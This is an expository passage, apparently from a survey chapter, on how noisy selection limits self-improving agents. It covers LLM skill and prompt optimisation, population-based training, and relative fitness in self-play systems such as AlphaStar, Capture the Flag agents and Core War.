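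An oracle that knew every skill's true quality would need fewer than five random candidates to do better than any of these rules did with all 100. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such agents stop improving because selection can't identify the improvements that language models propose.

The evidence that good proposals exist comes from a second pool of 100 skills, which the agent used 16 times on each of 10 other tasks. The agent succeeded in 49.2 percent of attempts with a random skill and in an estimated 61.8 percent with the best skill for each task. Most of this difference is the winner's curse again, because the same procedure gave 58.4 percent in simulated pools where all skills were equally good. The remaining 3.4 points suggest that some skills really were better, but under a different statistical assumption the excess shrank to 2.2 points and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

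The coin-toss result also depends on how little data the rules had. If two skills succeed in 50 and 55 percent of attempts, comparing one attempt of each and breaking ties at random picks the better one only 52.5 percent of the time. So the experiment shows that one attempt per skill is nearly useless for choosing between similar skills, but not that selection would fail with more attempts. One model produced all the attempts, on tasks from one benchmark. Zeng and colleagues also note that their results may not apply to evolving programs with deterministic scores, which a computer can easily recheck.

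Real selection loops usually add up results from several tasks, so another of their experiments is more informative about practice. They took complete runs of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, which had scored each candidate on one attempt at each of 18 tasks, and retested every version eight times per task. Scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the runs. On the retest, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

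### How many harmful edits get through

In *What Survives Self-Evolution*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to rewrite the prompt and tools of an agent that finds and moves objects in a simulated household. GEPA accepted a rewrite if it scored higher than its parent on a small batch of games. They compared selection with 3 and 10 games per decision. Some rewrites broke the file containing the agent's tools, which lowered its success rate by 12.7 points.

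With 3 games, GEPA accepted 4 of 9 broken files and 36 of 87 intact ones, which is about the same share. With 10 games, it accepted none of 12 broken files and 29 of 74 intact ones. The p-value for the difference at 10 games was 0.023, but it rose to 0.30 after Li and colleagues corrected for all the hypotheses they tested.

A second measurement gives clearer results. Li and colleagues tracked certain pieces of the agent's code and counted how often accepted rewrites had lost them. They compared this count with the number expected from how often the language models lost such code without selection. The ratio of observed to expected losses was 0.96 at 3 games (interval 0.83 to 1.11), so selection filtered out almost none of them. At 10 games the ratio was 0.14 (interval 0.00 to 0.34).

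Ten games were not enough to detect small losses. More than half of the deletions at 10 games came with a broken file, and selection seems to have rejected them mainly for that reason. Li and colleagues calculate that GEPA would still accept a change that loses 4.6 points 73% as often as a harmless one.

GEPA also accepts more rewrites of every kind when tests are longer. The original agent succeeded in 88 percent of games, so it would win every game in a 3-game test 69 percent of the time, and no rewrite can beat a perfect score. It would win every game in a 10-game test only 28 percent of the time. GEPA accepted 1.87 times as many tool rewrites with 10-game tests, so it is uncertain whether the agent lost code less often per proposed rewrite.

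### What better testing costs

The simplest way to tell a better agent from a luckier one is to run more trials. Averaging $r$ trials divides the variance of the error by $r$, as *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) notes, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many trials. When Zeng and colleagues scored each SkillOpt-Lite candidate on the average of 16 attempts per task instead of one, the mean final test score rose from 61.4 to 64.4 percent, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8 to 72.7 percent.

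With a fixed budget, longer tests mean fewer candidates. Suppose a program can afford 1,000 task attempts and keeps only the highest scorer, with the same spread of 5 points in true ability as before:

| Agents | Tasks per agent | Winner's expected true lead over the average agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 50 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 5.5 points |
| 5 | 200 | 4.8 points |

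The best balance between longer tests and more candidates depends on how much the candidates differ. When Hu and Tang's simple loop classified questions, the smaller model gained 13.7 points with 16 tasks and 24.2 with 256, but longer tests had no clear benefit on school mathematics. Under an equal budget, GEPA gained about as much with 16 tasks as with 256, because the shorter tests let it try about ten times as many candidates.

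A program can also require stronger evidence before accepting a change. In one version of population-based training, for example, an agent copies another only if a t-test finds the other significantly better. But a stricter test also rejects many real improvements. Hu and Tang tried McNemar's test, which counts the tasks that only one of two agents solved. With 16 tasks and the usual 5 percent threshold, using the test reduced the true gain on question classification from 13.7 to 6.3 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 1.8 for the larger one.

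*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so it never needs more attempts than a simple comparison of scores and often needs fewer. As published, however, it accepts a new version only when wins exceed losses by at least eight, which rarely happens in a 16-task test. It also limits the risk of a false acceptance in each decision, not over a whole run, so at a threshold of 5 percent, 100 useless candidates could still lead to about five false acceptances. According to Hu and Tang, even the guarantee for a single decision fails if the program first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the tasks.

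Testing in stages saves attempts by giving every agent a short test and only the promising ones a longer one. GEPA does this, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents, tests them on progressively larger sets of tasks. Such and colleagues also did this in their Atari runs, where they retested only the ten top scorers. This added 300 episodes to each generation's first 1,000, whereas retesting every network would have added 30,000.

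A later stage can also catch harmful edits that passed an earlier one. In Li and colleagues' runs with 30 games per decision, 17 of 136 accepted rewrites still changed or lost a useful table of where to look for objects. GEPA then chose each run's final agent by its average score on 40 other games, and none of the chosen agents had lost the table.

But an agent that is unlucky in the first stage never reaches the second. Suppose 100 agents take a 10-task test and the top ten go on. In the population above, an agent whose true ability is 10 points above average would miss the cut about three times in four. Splitting a small test in two also makes each half noisier. When Hu and Tang's program chose the best version on 8 tasks and confirmed it on another 8, the final agents scored 1.6 points lower on average than when it used a single comparison on all 16, a difference small enough to be due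 to chance.

None of these methods makes the winner's selection score a fair estimate of its ability. A fair estimate requires a new test that played no part in choosing the winner. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 unused tasks, which took 128 attempts, a tenth of the number the loop used to test candidates. This removed the average overstatement and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The average true gain was only 6.2 points, so the estimate was still too rough to show whether a typical run had improved the agent.

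## Copying agents while they learn

The checkers and Atari networks changed only by random mutation. In *population-based training*, or PBT, the agents also learn by gradient descent between rounds of copying. Selection is then needed only to choose which partly trained agents continue, and with which settings.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced PBT in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). They wanted a better way to choose *hyperparameters*, the settings of the training process, such as the learning rate, which is the step size $\eta$ in gradient descent. Training is unstable if the learning rate is too large and slow if it is too small, and the best value often changes during training. An engineer can try different settings one after another, but this takes many training runs. Random search starts many runs at once with random settings and keeps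 the best, but it uses much of the computing on bad settings. PBT starts like random search and then lets the runs copy from each other. It takes about as long as a single training run if there are enough computers to train all the agents at once.

### The procedure

Each agent has its own weights and settings and goes through a cycle of five operations:

1. *Step*: the agent learns by gradient descent with its current settings.
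2. *Eval*: the program measures the agent's score, for example its average points over the last 10 episodes of a game.
3. *Ready*: the program checks whether the agent has trained long enough since its last turn at copying. In the reinforcement learning experiments, this took between 1 and 10 million of the agent's actions.
4. *Exploit*: if the agent is doing badly compared with the others, the program replaces its weights and settings with those of a better agent.
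5. *Explore*: the program alters the copied settings, and the agent goes back to learning.

An agent that does well enough skips the last two operations and keeps its settings. The agents don't have to wait for one another, because each saves its weights, settings and score in shared storage, where the others can read them at any time.

Jaderberg and colleagues used two main rules for copying. Under truncation selection, an agent in the bottom 20 percent of the ranking copies a random agent from the top 20 percent. Under the other rule, the program picks another agent at random and compares the two agents' scores from their last 10 episodes. The weaker agent copies the stronger only if the difference is significant under Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of scores to vary by different amounts. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the stronger agent's average score would need to be higher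 by about 0.9 standard deviations of a single episode's score.

The program alters each setting by multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, or sometimes by drawing a new value from the original range. Raising and lowering a setting once each leaves it at 0.96 of its old value, so many random changes would slowly shrink a typical setting even without selection. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, avoided this for the learning rate by using factors that cancel out, such as 0.8 and 1.25.

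Copying is rare compared with gradient descent steps. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) therefore models PBT as continuous learning interrupted by occasional jumps, in which one agent copies another's weights. In this model, the chance of copying an agent is proportional to the exponential of its score. Unlike in roulette-wheel selection, adding 100 points to every agent's score doesn't change these chances.

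### An example with two workers

PBT can select networks by a different measure from the one gradient descent improves. Translation software, for example, learns to predict the next word, but engineers judge it by its BLEU score, which measures how closely its translations match human ones. Gradient descent usually can't improve BLEU directly, but PBT can rank networks by it.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has only two weights. Its true quality is

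$Q = 1.2-(\theta_0^2+\theta_1^2)$

which is highest, at 1.2, when both weights are zero. The program can measure $Q$, but gradient descent has to follow the slope of a stand-in:

$\hat Q = 1.2-(h_0\theta_0^2+h_1\theta_1^2)$

Worker A has the settings $(h_0, h_1) = (1, 0)$, so its training shrinks only the first weight. Worker B has (0, 1) and shrinks only the second. Both workers start with both weights at 0.9, where $Q$ is −0.42. On its own, neither worker can raise $Q$ above 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39, because one of its weights stays at 0.9.

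Suppose that each training step shrinks a weight by 10 percent and that the weaker worker copies the stronger one's weights every four steps. Each worker keeps its own settings, so the example shows the effect of copying alone.

| Steps | Weights of A | $Q$ of A | Weights of B | $Q$ of B | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59, 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.90, 0.59 | 0.04 | A tie, so let B copy A |
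| 8 | 0.39, 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.59, 0.59 | 0.50 | A copies B |
| 12 | 0.39, 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.59, 0.39 | 0.70 | Another tie |

After eight steps, B has passed the limit of 0.39 because A trained B's first weight and B trained the second. If they continue like this, both workers approach 1.2. Jaderberg and colleagues also changed the settings slightly after each copy, but found that most of the improvement in this example came from copying the weights.

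### Inheriting what the parent learned

In PBT, the new copy starts with everything its parent has learned. Researchers call this kind of inheritance *Lamarckian*, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on to their offspring what they acquire during their lives. Genes don't carry learned skills, so a pianist's children have to learn the piano from the beginning. Jaderberg and colleagues cite earlier Lamarckian algorithms that also passed on trained weights while they evolved the settings.

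If agents inherited only the settings, each generation would need a full training run to learn the task from scratch. When they also inherit the weights, many generations fit into one run. In the translation experiment, each network trained for 400,000 steps and could copy another every 2,000 steps, or about 200 times.

Lamarckian inheritance also makes it harder to tell which settings are good. An agent's score depends on its current settings and on everything its ancestors learned with other settings. A poor setting can therefore spread because a strong agent happened to be using it. Copying can also spread lucky discoveries, which is often useful in reinforcement learning. If one agent stumbles on a good strategy, its copies inherit it, so the rest of the population doesn't have to find it by chance.

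### The results of 2017

Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with random search for the game-playing agents, giving both methods the same number of agents and the same amount of training. In the table, 100 percent is a human player's performance.

| Task | Population | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 three-dimensional levels | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| Four Atari games | 80 | 147% | 181% |
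| StarCraft II, six mini-games | 30 | 36% | 39% |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |

These agents are now of historical interest, and their gains from PBT were uneven. In DeepMind Lab, PBT raised the score on one maze from 114 to 149 but slightly lowered scores on two of the 15 levels. It made no difference in the StarCraft II game of collecting minerals and gas. In translation, the gain from PBT was smaller than the gain from ordinary tuning, which had started from a score of 21.23 with the network's original settings.

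PBT found sensible schedules for the settings without any hints. In machine translation, the learning rate started small, jumped by a factor of about a thousand and then declined gradually, much like the schedule that experts had worked out by hand.

In another experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues used PBT to train networks to generate small images. The usual measure of image quality, the Inception score, relies on a large image classifier. They used a smaller classifier to select networks and kept the usual one for the final test, so that selection could not directly inflate the result. The final score rose from 6.45 to 6.89 with truncation selection and to 6.74 with tournaments of two.

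### Which parts of the method matter

PBT needs a fairly large population. Jaderberg and colleagues repeated the Atari experiments with different population sizes, running each version three times. The table shows how much better or worse the best agent did with PBT than with a random search of the same size.

| Game | 10 agents | 20 agents | 40 agents | 80 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | −13% | +49% | +41% | +47% |
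| Gravitar | +4% | +8% | +12% | +26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | −2% | +8% | +32% | +38% |
| Enduro | +7% | +18% | +7% | +6% |

With 10 agents, PBT was worse than random search on two of the four games. A small population soon consists of close relatives, and if their common ancestor had a mediocre strategy, they may all get stuck with it. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that 20 to 40 agents are enough for consistent improvements.

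They also tested copying only the weights or only the settings, on four DeepMind Lab levels with 20 agents. Random search averaged 58 percent of human performance on these levels, and full PBT averaged 68 percent. Copying only the weights gave 55 percent, better than random search on two levels and worse on the other two. Copying only the settings gave 43 percent. The two parts probably depend on each other, because bad settings soon spoil good weights, and settings that suit a well-trained agent may not suit one that has learned little. However, the test covered only four levels, and the effects varied a lot between them.

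PBT also benefits from changing the settings during training. Jaderberg and colleagues took the settings that PBT had reached by the end of training and used them from start to finish in new runs, which did worse than full PBT.

The family trees for an Atari game and the image experiment show that all the agents at the end descended from a single initial agent. PBT makes this outcome almost inevitable. When an agent copies another, it takes all its weights from that agent, so the number of initial agents with descendants in the population can fall but never rise. Chance alone would eventually produce the same result, so it is not evidence that this initial agent was better than the others. Several other lineages survived for a long time, which kept alternatives in the population.

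In population-based training (PBT), agents can keep improving even when they all descend from one ancestor. They inherit that ancestor's early choices, but their different settings and experiences lead them to learn different things.

### Selection for early gains

The score measures how good an agent is now, but the engineer wants the best agent at the end of training. PBT is *greedy*, meaning that it favours whatever improves the score soonest. For example, lowering the learning rate usually improves a network at once, because smaller steps let it settle into the best solution nearby. But smaller steps also make it harder to find a better solution further away. A network whose learning rate drops early will score well at first, so PBT will copy its weights and low learning rate to other networks.

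Dalibard and Jaderberg measured the damage on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The usual hand-tuned schedule keeps the learning rate high for the first 30 passes through the training images, then cuts it to a tenth, and cuts it again after 60 and 80 passes. PBT trained 50 networks that could copy each other about every two passes, and it lowered the learning rate from the start. New networks trained with the schedules PBT found recognised 71.7 percent of the test images, compared with 76.6 percent for networks trained with the hand-tuned schedule.

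To make PBT less greedy, FIRE PBT divides the population into groups. The first group runs ordinary PBT. In the second, FIRE PBT judges a network by how fast it would improve with the first group's settings. Suppose network X is still learning at a high rate and has an accuracy of 60 percent, while network Y has lowered its rate and reached 65 percent. Ordinary PBT would copy Y. FIRE PBT trains a copy of each with the low learning rate used in the first group. If X's copy improves faster once it reaches Y's level, FIRE PBT ranks X higher. If a copy is improving significantly faster than the best network in the first group, its weights replace that network's weights. The final network has therefore learned at a high rate first and a low rate afterwards, as in a good hand-tuned schedule. Adding more groups allows longer schedules.

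With 50 networks, FIRE PBT found schedules that reached 76.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, almost exactly the same as the hand-tuned schedule. It also learned faster than PBT or random search on two simulated walking tasks, though Dalibard and Jaderberg ran each method only three times. Matching a known schedule took 50 times as much computing as training one network, so the method makes more sense for tasks where nobody knows a good schedule yet.

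FIRE PBT assumes that if two networks have similar scores and settings, the one that is improving faster will end up better. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) calls this a strong assumption and proposes letting some agents train for longer before judging them. It splits 32 agents into four groups of eight, and the slowest group copies once for every 50 times that the fastest does. If an agent in a fast group falls behind one in a slower group, selection for short-term gains may have held it back, so it copies the slower agent's weights and settings. If an agent in a slow group falls behind one in a faster group, it copies only the weights and takes its settings from the best agent in its own group. This way, the slow group can use the fast group's progress without adopting settings that favor short-term gains.

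Doulazmi and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, where ordinary PBT can do well early but fall behind random search in very long runs. Their version scored significantly higher in the long run. It helped even when the program never changed any settings, because copying replaces unlucky agents with lucky ones. In the same kind of experiment, ordinary PBT could fail simply because its agents became too similar.

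### How often to copy

The time between rounds of copying strongly affects the results. Frequent copying adapts the settings quickly but favors agents that improve early, while rare copying makes PBT more like random search. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) compared intervals between 1 and 33 percent of the training time, using eight agents. Longer intervals worked best on a simulated humanoid, but shorter ones worked better on a one-legged hopper, so an engineer can't know the right interval for a new task in advance.

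Chebykin and colleagues' method starts with an interval of 1 percent and doubles it whenever progress stalls. At each restart, half of the networks get new random weights, and the rest keep their old weights, weakened and with noise added. On eight tasks, this did much better than five earlier versions of PBT whose interval had not been tuned. When Chebykin and colleagues tried four intervals for each earlier version and counted only the best result, one version scored slightly higher than their method, but the difference was not significant. FIRE PBT came last, probably because eight agents are too few to divide into groups. None of the tests used transformers, the networks behind current language models.

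Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020), in *One-Shot Bayes Opt with Probabilistic Population Based Training*, replaced the random changes to settings with predictions from a statistical model of which settings improve the score. This can save computing, but the search is still greedy if the model predicts short-term improvement. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, found that versions with such models tended to be greedier than those without them. The versions with models did well when early gains led to better final results and badly when they didn't. No version was best in both cases, so correcting for greed doesn't always help.

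### Training language models in a population

PBT is now an established tool for reinforcement learning in simulators, where training dozens of agents at once is practical. Several software libraries include it, and Ray's *Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization* is a tutorial for one implementation. Researchers have also used PBT to train agents that play Quake III and StarCraft II, scoring them by matches between agents.

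Copying agents while they learn has been much rarer in training language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) ran one of the first systematic tests in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight copies of a model with 4 or 9 billion weights by reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics, programming and office tasks. Each copy used four graphics processors for 66 to 90 hours.

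Xu and colleagues changed the copying rules because the models' scores were noisy and frequent copying would have made the models too similar. The program alters a model only if it scores in the bottom quarter. If that model is moderately far behind the best one, the program changes its settings but keeps its weights. The program replaces its weights with another model's only if it is far behind. The donor can be a current leader or an earlier saved version that scored at least as well as the current best. Some settings make each training step much slower, so the program compares models after equal running time rather than equal numbers of steps.

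On all four sets of tasks, the population did better on average than eight separate runs with the same computing budget. The table shows the puzzle results with well-tuned initial settings and with deliberately poor ones. The best model is the one that scored highest on a separate set of validation puzzles.

| Initial settings | Method | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | Separate runs | 75.4% | 78.0% |
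| Well tuned | Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% |
| Well tuned | Copying and altered settings | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| Poor | Separate runs | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Poor | Copying only | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Poor | Copying and altered settings | 76.4% | 76.7% |

With good initial settings, the population hardly improved the best model, which is the one an engineer would normally keep. The population's average was higher mainly because copying had replaced the weaker models. With poor settings, the separate runs improved at first and then collapsed, while the population recovered. So on these puzzles, PBT mostly protected against bad settings. Xu and colleagues report larger average gains on the other tasks. But the eight models in a population copy from each other, so they aren't eight independent tests of the method.

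To test whether PBT had only found better settings, Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of one population into a single fixed set and started eight separate runs with it. These runs beat the original separate runs but not the population, which agrees with the 2017 result on DeepMind Lab. A fixed set can't reproduce the changes that occurred during the puzzle training, when the learning rate rose early and fell later, and the models tended to write more answers per puzzle towards the end.

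A language model could also make the decisions about copying and settings. *LLMZero* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents adjust the training of another model, but the system extends only one training run at a time. The paper suggests combining it with PBT as a natural next step. Xu and colleagues made a first attempt at such a combination and found that the results depended heavily on the choice of agent and the wording of its instructions.

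## Agents scored against one another

The checkers networks earned their points by playing one another instead of taking a fixed test, so each network's total depended on how well the others played. A score that depends on an agent's current rivals is called *relative fitness*. With relative fitness, the programmer doesn't have to write a test, and the opponents get stronger as the agents improve. But it only ranks the agents against one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them has improved.

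Rock, paper, scissors is the standard example. Suppose every agent in a large population always plays the same move, and a win earns 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. If $r$ and $p$ are the shares of agents that play rock and paper, a scissors player scores on average

$F_{\text{scissors}} = \dfrac{1}{2}+\dfrac{p-r}{2}$

because scissors beats paper and loses to rock. The program fills each new population by fitness-proportional selection, without mutation:

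| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Score of a scissors player | Average score of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2% | 72% | 26% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 4% | 0% | 96% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 76% | 0% | 24% | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The most common move changes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The program favoured the higher-scoring moves in every round, yet the population in round 16 plays no better than the one it started with. The average score can't leave 0.50, because every game awards exactly one point. (In a population of 100, paper would probably have died out by round 11, and the cycle could continue only after a mutation brought it back.)

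The scissors players never changed, but their score nearly tripled in six rounds because paper had spread. So a rising win rate against current rivals doesn't prove that an agent has improved. And if all agents improve equally, their win rates stay the same.

Agents that learn by gradient descent can also cycle through strategies. In *self-play*, an agent learns by playing against itself, and it may keep beating its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of a program for the video game StarCraft II, describes such an agent as "chasing its tail". One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, in which the agent trains against a mixture of all its past versions. If the mixture contains rock, paper and scissors in equal parts, every move scores 0.50 against it, so the agent gains nothing by switching moves.

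### Evolving rewards for Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents by having them play Capture the Flag against each other in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent saw only the pixels of its own view, and the map changed from game to game.

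For each training game, the program picked one agent at random and then three more, preferring agents that the first had about an even chance of beating. It estimated these chances from Elo ratings, which chess players also use. It then split the four agents into two teams at random. The result of an even match is hard to predict, so it provides more information.

A single result after 4,500 actions was too little feedback for reinforcement learning, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own *internal rewards*, 13 numbers that set the reward for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that opponent back to base. The agents learned by gradient descent to collect these rewards, while population-based training selected agents by their estimated chance of winning. The threshold for copying was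 a win probability of 70 percent, and the copies inherited internal rewards as well as weights and settings. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5 percent chance of changing by a fifth.

Early in training, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents capture the flag doubled. Towards the end, the agents also defended their own base more.

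Jaderberg and colleagues tested simpler versions of their agent to see what each part of the method added. They used a game without opponents, in which two copies of an agent fetch flags together. The game tested navigation and teamwork, and none of the agents had practised it. An agent trained by self-play with the game's standard points fetched 9 flags per match. Training in a population raised this to 14, and replacing the standard points with evolved rewards raised it to 23. The full agent, whose network also worked on two timescales, fetched 37.

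In a tournament with 40 experienced human players, pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. The agents reacted about twice as fast and aimed better, but they still won more often than humans when their accuracy was reduced to a human level.

Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses in the agents. On one fixed map, after six hours of practice, they beat the agents consistently by studying the routes the agents preferred and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 percent of the time. Training could hardly have exposed this weakness, because relative fitness penalises a weakness only if some rival exploits it, and the maps kept changing, so no rival had the chance to study an agent's routes.

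Unlike simply copying winners, population-based training gives a newly altered agent time to learn, in this case 1,000 games, so a promising variant could survive a bad start. The population also supplied teammates and opponents with different rewards. But all players came from the current population, so a style of play disappeared with the last agent that used it. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse among the method's limitations.

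### AlphaStar's league

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar in a *league*, a growing collection of current and past agents. Each StarCraft II player chooses one of three races with different units, then builds a base and an army. Many units are strong against some opponents and weak against others, so strategies can form cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors.

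All agents first learned to imitate the human players in 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then continued with reinforcement learning. From time to time, the program saved a frozen copy of an agent, which stayed in the league as an opponent. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

Three of the twelve were *main agents*, one for each race, which trained to beat everyone. They played 35 percent of their games against current main agents and 50 percent against frozen players from the whole league. The remaining 15 percent were mostly against players that they had forgotten how to beat. When choosing frozen opponents, the program favoured the difficult ones:

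$P(B) \propto (1-w_B)^q$

Here $w_B$ is the agent's chance of beating player $B$, and a larger $q$ concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose $q$ is 2 and an agent beats three frozen players 90, 70 and 40 percent of the time. It will play 2 percent of its games against the first, 20 percent against the second and 78 percent against the third. If opponents were chosen evenly, an agent that always lost to one of 900 players would lose only about 0.1 percent of its games to that player, so there would be little pressure to correct the weakness.

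The other nine agents were *exploiters*, meant to expose weaknesses. Three trained only against the main agents. When one of these beat all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or ran out of time, the program saved a copy and reset the exploiter to what it had learned from human games. The exploiter could then find a different weakness. The other six trained against the whole league. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who practise a particular strategy to help a player improve, without trying to beat everyone themselves.

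Suppose an exploiter beats the best agent every time with a surprise attack but loses to most other players. Selection that only copies winners and discards losers would rank it near the bottom and replace it with a copy of a higher-ranked agent, perhaps the one it beats. The league kept exploiters like this, so the main agents had to keep defending against their attacks. It also kept old main agents that the new ones might forget how to beat. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that plain self-play reached a high rating but was more forgetful, as measured by its worst result against its own past versions.

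AlphaStar used little selection by copying winners. Its agents improved by gradient descent, and the frozen players served only as opponents.

On the game's official online server, AlphaStar's final agents rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players with all three races. Agents trained only by imitation rated above 84 percent of players on average. The main agents also improved against a separate set of agents outside the league, each of which followed a particular human strategy. Both results are better evidence of progress than wins within the league. However, the final versions played only 30 games per race, under anonymous accounts, so the ratings don't show how well people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly. According to a later study, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, exploiters find weaknesses much better if they train towards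 specific goals.

### A panel that selection never touches

Opponents outside the population can measure progress because selection doesn't change them. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, include such opponents in a formal model of a population of $N$ agents. Each generation adds $k$ children and removes $k$ agents. Each child combines a randomly chosen *recipient* with a *donor*, which is more likely to be a high-ranked agent. The chance of removal is proportional to an agent's rank. With 12 agents, the lowest-ranked has a 15 percent chance of being removed first, and the best has a 1 percent chance. Children can't be removed in their first generation because they have no score yet.

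The model uses two scores:

$\phi_i = \dfrac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{j\in O_i} m(i,j) \qquad\qquad \theta_i = \dfrac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B} m(i,b)$

Here $m(i,j)$ is agent $i$'s expected score against agent $j$. The relative fitness $\phi_i$, which determines the ranking, is the average of $m(i,j)$ over $O_i$, a random sample of current rivals. The second score, $\theta_i$, is the average over $B$, a *reference panel* of opponents that the programmer fixes at the start. Selection does not use $\theta_i$ or change the panel, so values of $\theta_i$ from different generations are comparable.

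In rock, paper, scissors, a panel with one player of each move would give every agent a score of 0.50 in every generation, showing that the population is cycling without improving. A panel of three rock players would make the spread of paper look like progress and the spread of scissors look like decline. The panel therefore has to be varied, and even then it only measures how agents do against its members.

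The average panel score can also rise without any agent getting better, as the average did in the five-agent game. Chong and colleagues split its expected change in one generation into three parts:

$\Delta\bar\theta = \dfrac{k}{N}\left[\,G+\mu-\dfrac{2}{N+1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,\theta)\right]$

$G$ is the average gain from what children inherit from their donors, and $\mu$ is the average effect of the rewriting. The last term comes from removing agents. Rank 1 is the best, so the covariance between rank $r$ and panel score $\theta$ is negative when the agents that beat their rivals also do well against the panel. Removal then raises the average even if the children inherit nothing. Removal alone cannot raise the average above the best starting agent's score, so Chong and colleagues count a run as progress only if its final average exceeds that score.

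They applied this standard to 12 agents that used the same language model with different short instructions. The agents negotiated in pairs over three items, and the program replaced two of them in each of 40 generations. Six of the starting agents formed the panel. In one version, the model wrote each child's instruction from scratch after reading the recipient's instruction and a few of the donor's replies. The average panel score rose from 0.66 to 0.738, but the children did no better than their recipients, and the best starting agent had scored 0.771.

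In another version, the model summarised the donor's replies as short rules and added them to the recipient's instruction. The average rose from 0.65 to 0.850, and all three runs ended above the best starting agent. The children scored on average 0.028 higher than their recipients.

The standard for comparison, the best starting score, depends partly on luck. It varied from 0.737 to 0.880 between runs when each agent played only six matches, so Chong and colleagues pooled 54 matches for each agent. The experiment covered one model and one task, and it did not test whether relative fitness works better than a fixed score. In the runs that added text to instructions, between five and ten of the 12 final agents were duplicates of another agent.

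### Old champions in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) combined past opponents with an outside test. It used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. Each warrior tries to make the others crash, for example by placing a harmful instruction where another warrior is about to read. In every round, the language model repeatedly modified warriors, and the algorithm selected those that did best in a battle with the champions of earlier rounds. The winner became the next champion and was not modified again.

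Within each round, MAP-Elites sorts warriors into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use. A new warrior only has to outscore the one already in its cell. The grid is an *archive*, a store of past agents that can still become parents. It keeps weak warriors with unusual behaviour, which copying only the winners would discard. When Kumar and colleagues made all warriors compete for a single cell, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

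They first evolved warriors against each of 294 human-written opponents, one at a time. Together, the resulting warriors could beat or tie 96.3 percent of the human-written ones. Most had specialized in beating one opponent, and the average evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9 percent on its own.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the full procedure 96 times and counted cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. They found 77 percent fewer cycles when each new warrior faced up to ten past champions instead of only the latest. They also tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that were not used in selection. The share that a champion could beat or tie rose over the rounds, even when the warriors had evolved against only the latest champion, so a population can cycle and still make progress. The best warrior they show beat 80 percent of the human-written ones.

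Champions from separate runs became more alike in their results but not in their code, though this trend was weak and visible only across many runs.

### Tournaments without copying

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has code agents compete repeatedly but doesn't replace the losers. Code agents are language models with tools for writing and running programs. Each agent writes a program that plays Gomoku (a five-in-a-row game), poker, chess or bridge. After a tournament, all agents receive the game logs, the ranking and their rivals' code, and revise their programs for the next round. Two further tasks measure code efficiency instead of using matches.

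CATArena enters the same agents in every round, however badly they do, so it does not select by duplicating winners. Strategies can still spread, because an agent can imitate a stronger rival's code. In poker, two agents abandoned their own approach and copied a rival's, and the agents' scores moved closer together over the rounds. The programs vary and inherit much of their code, as Lewontin's conditions require, but the agents decide what to copy.

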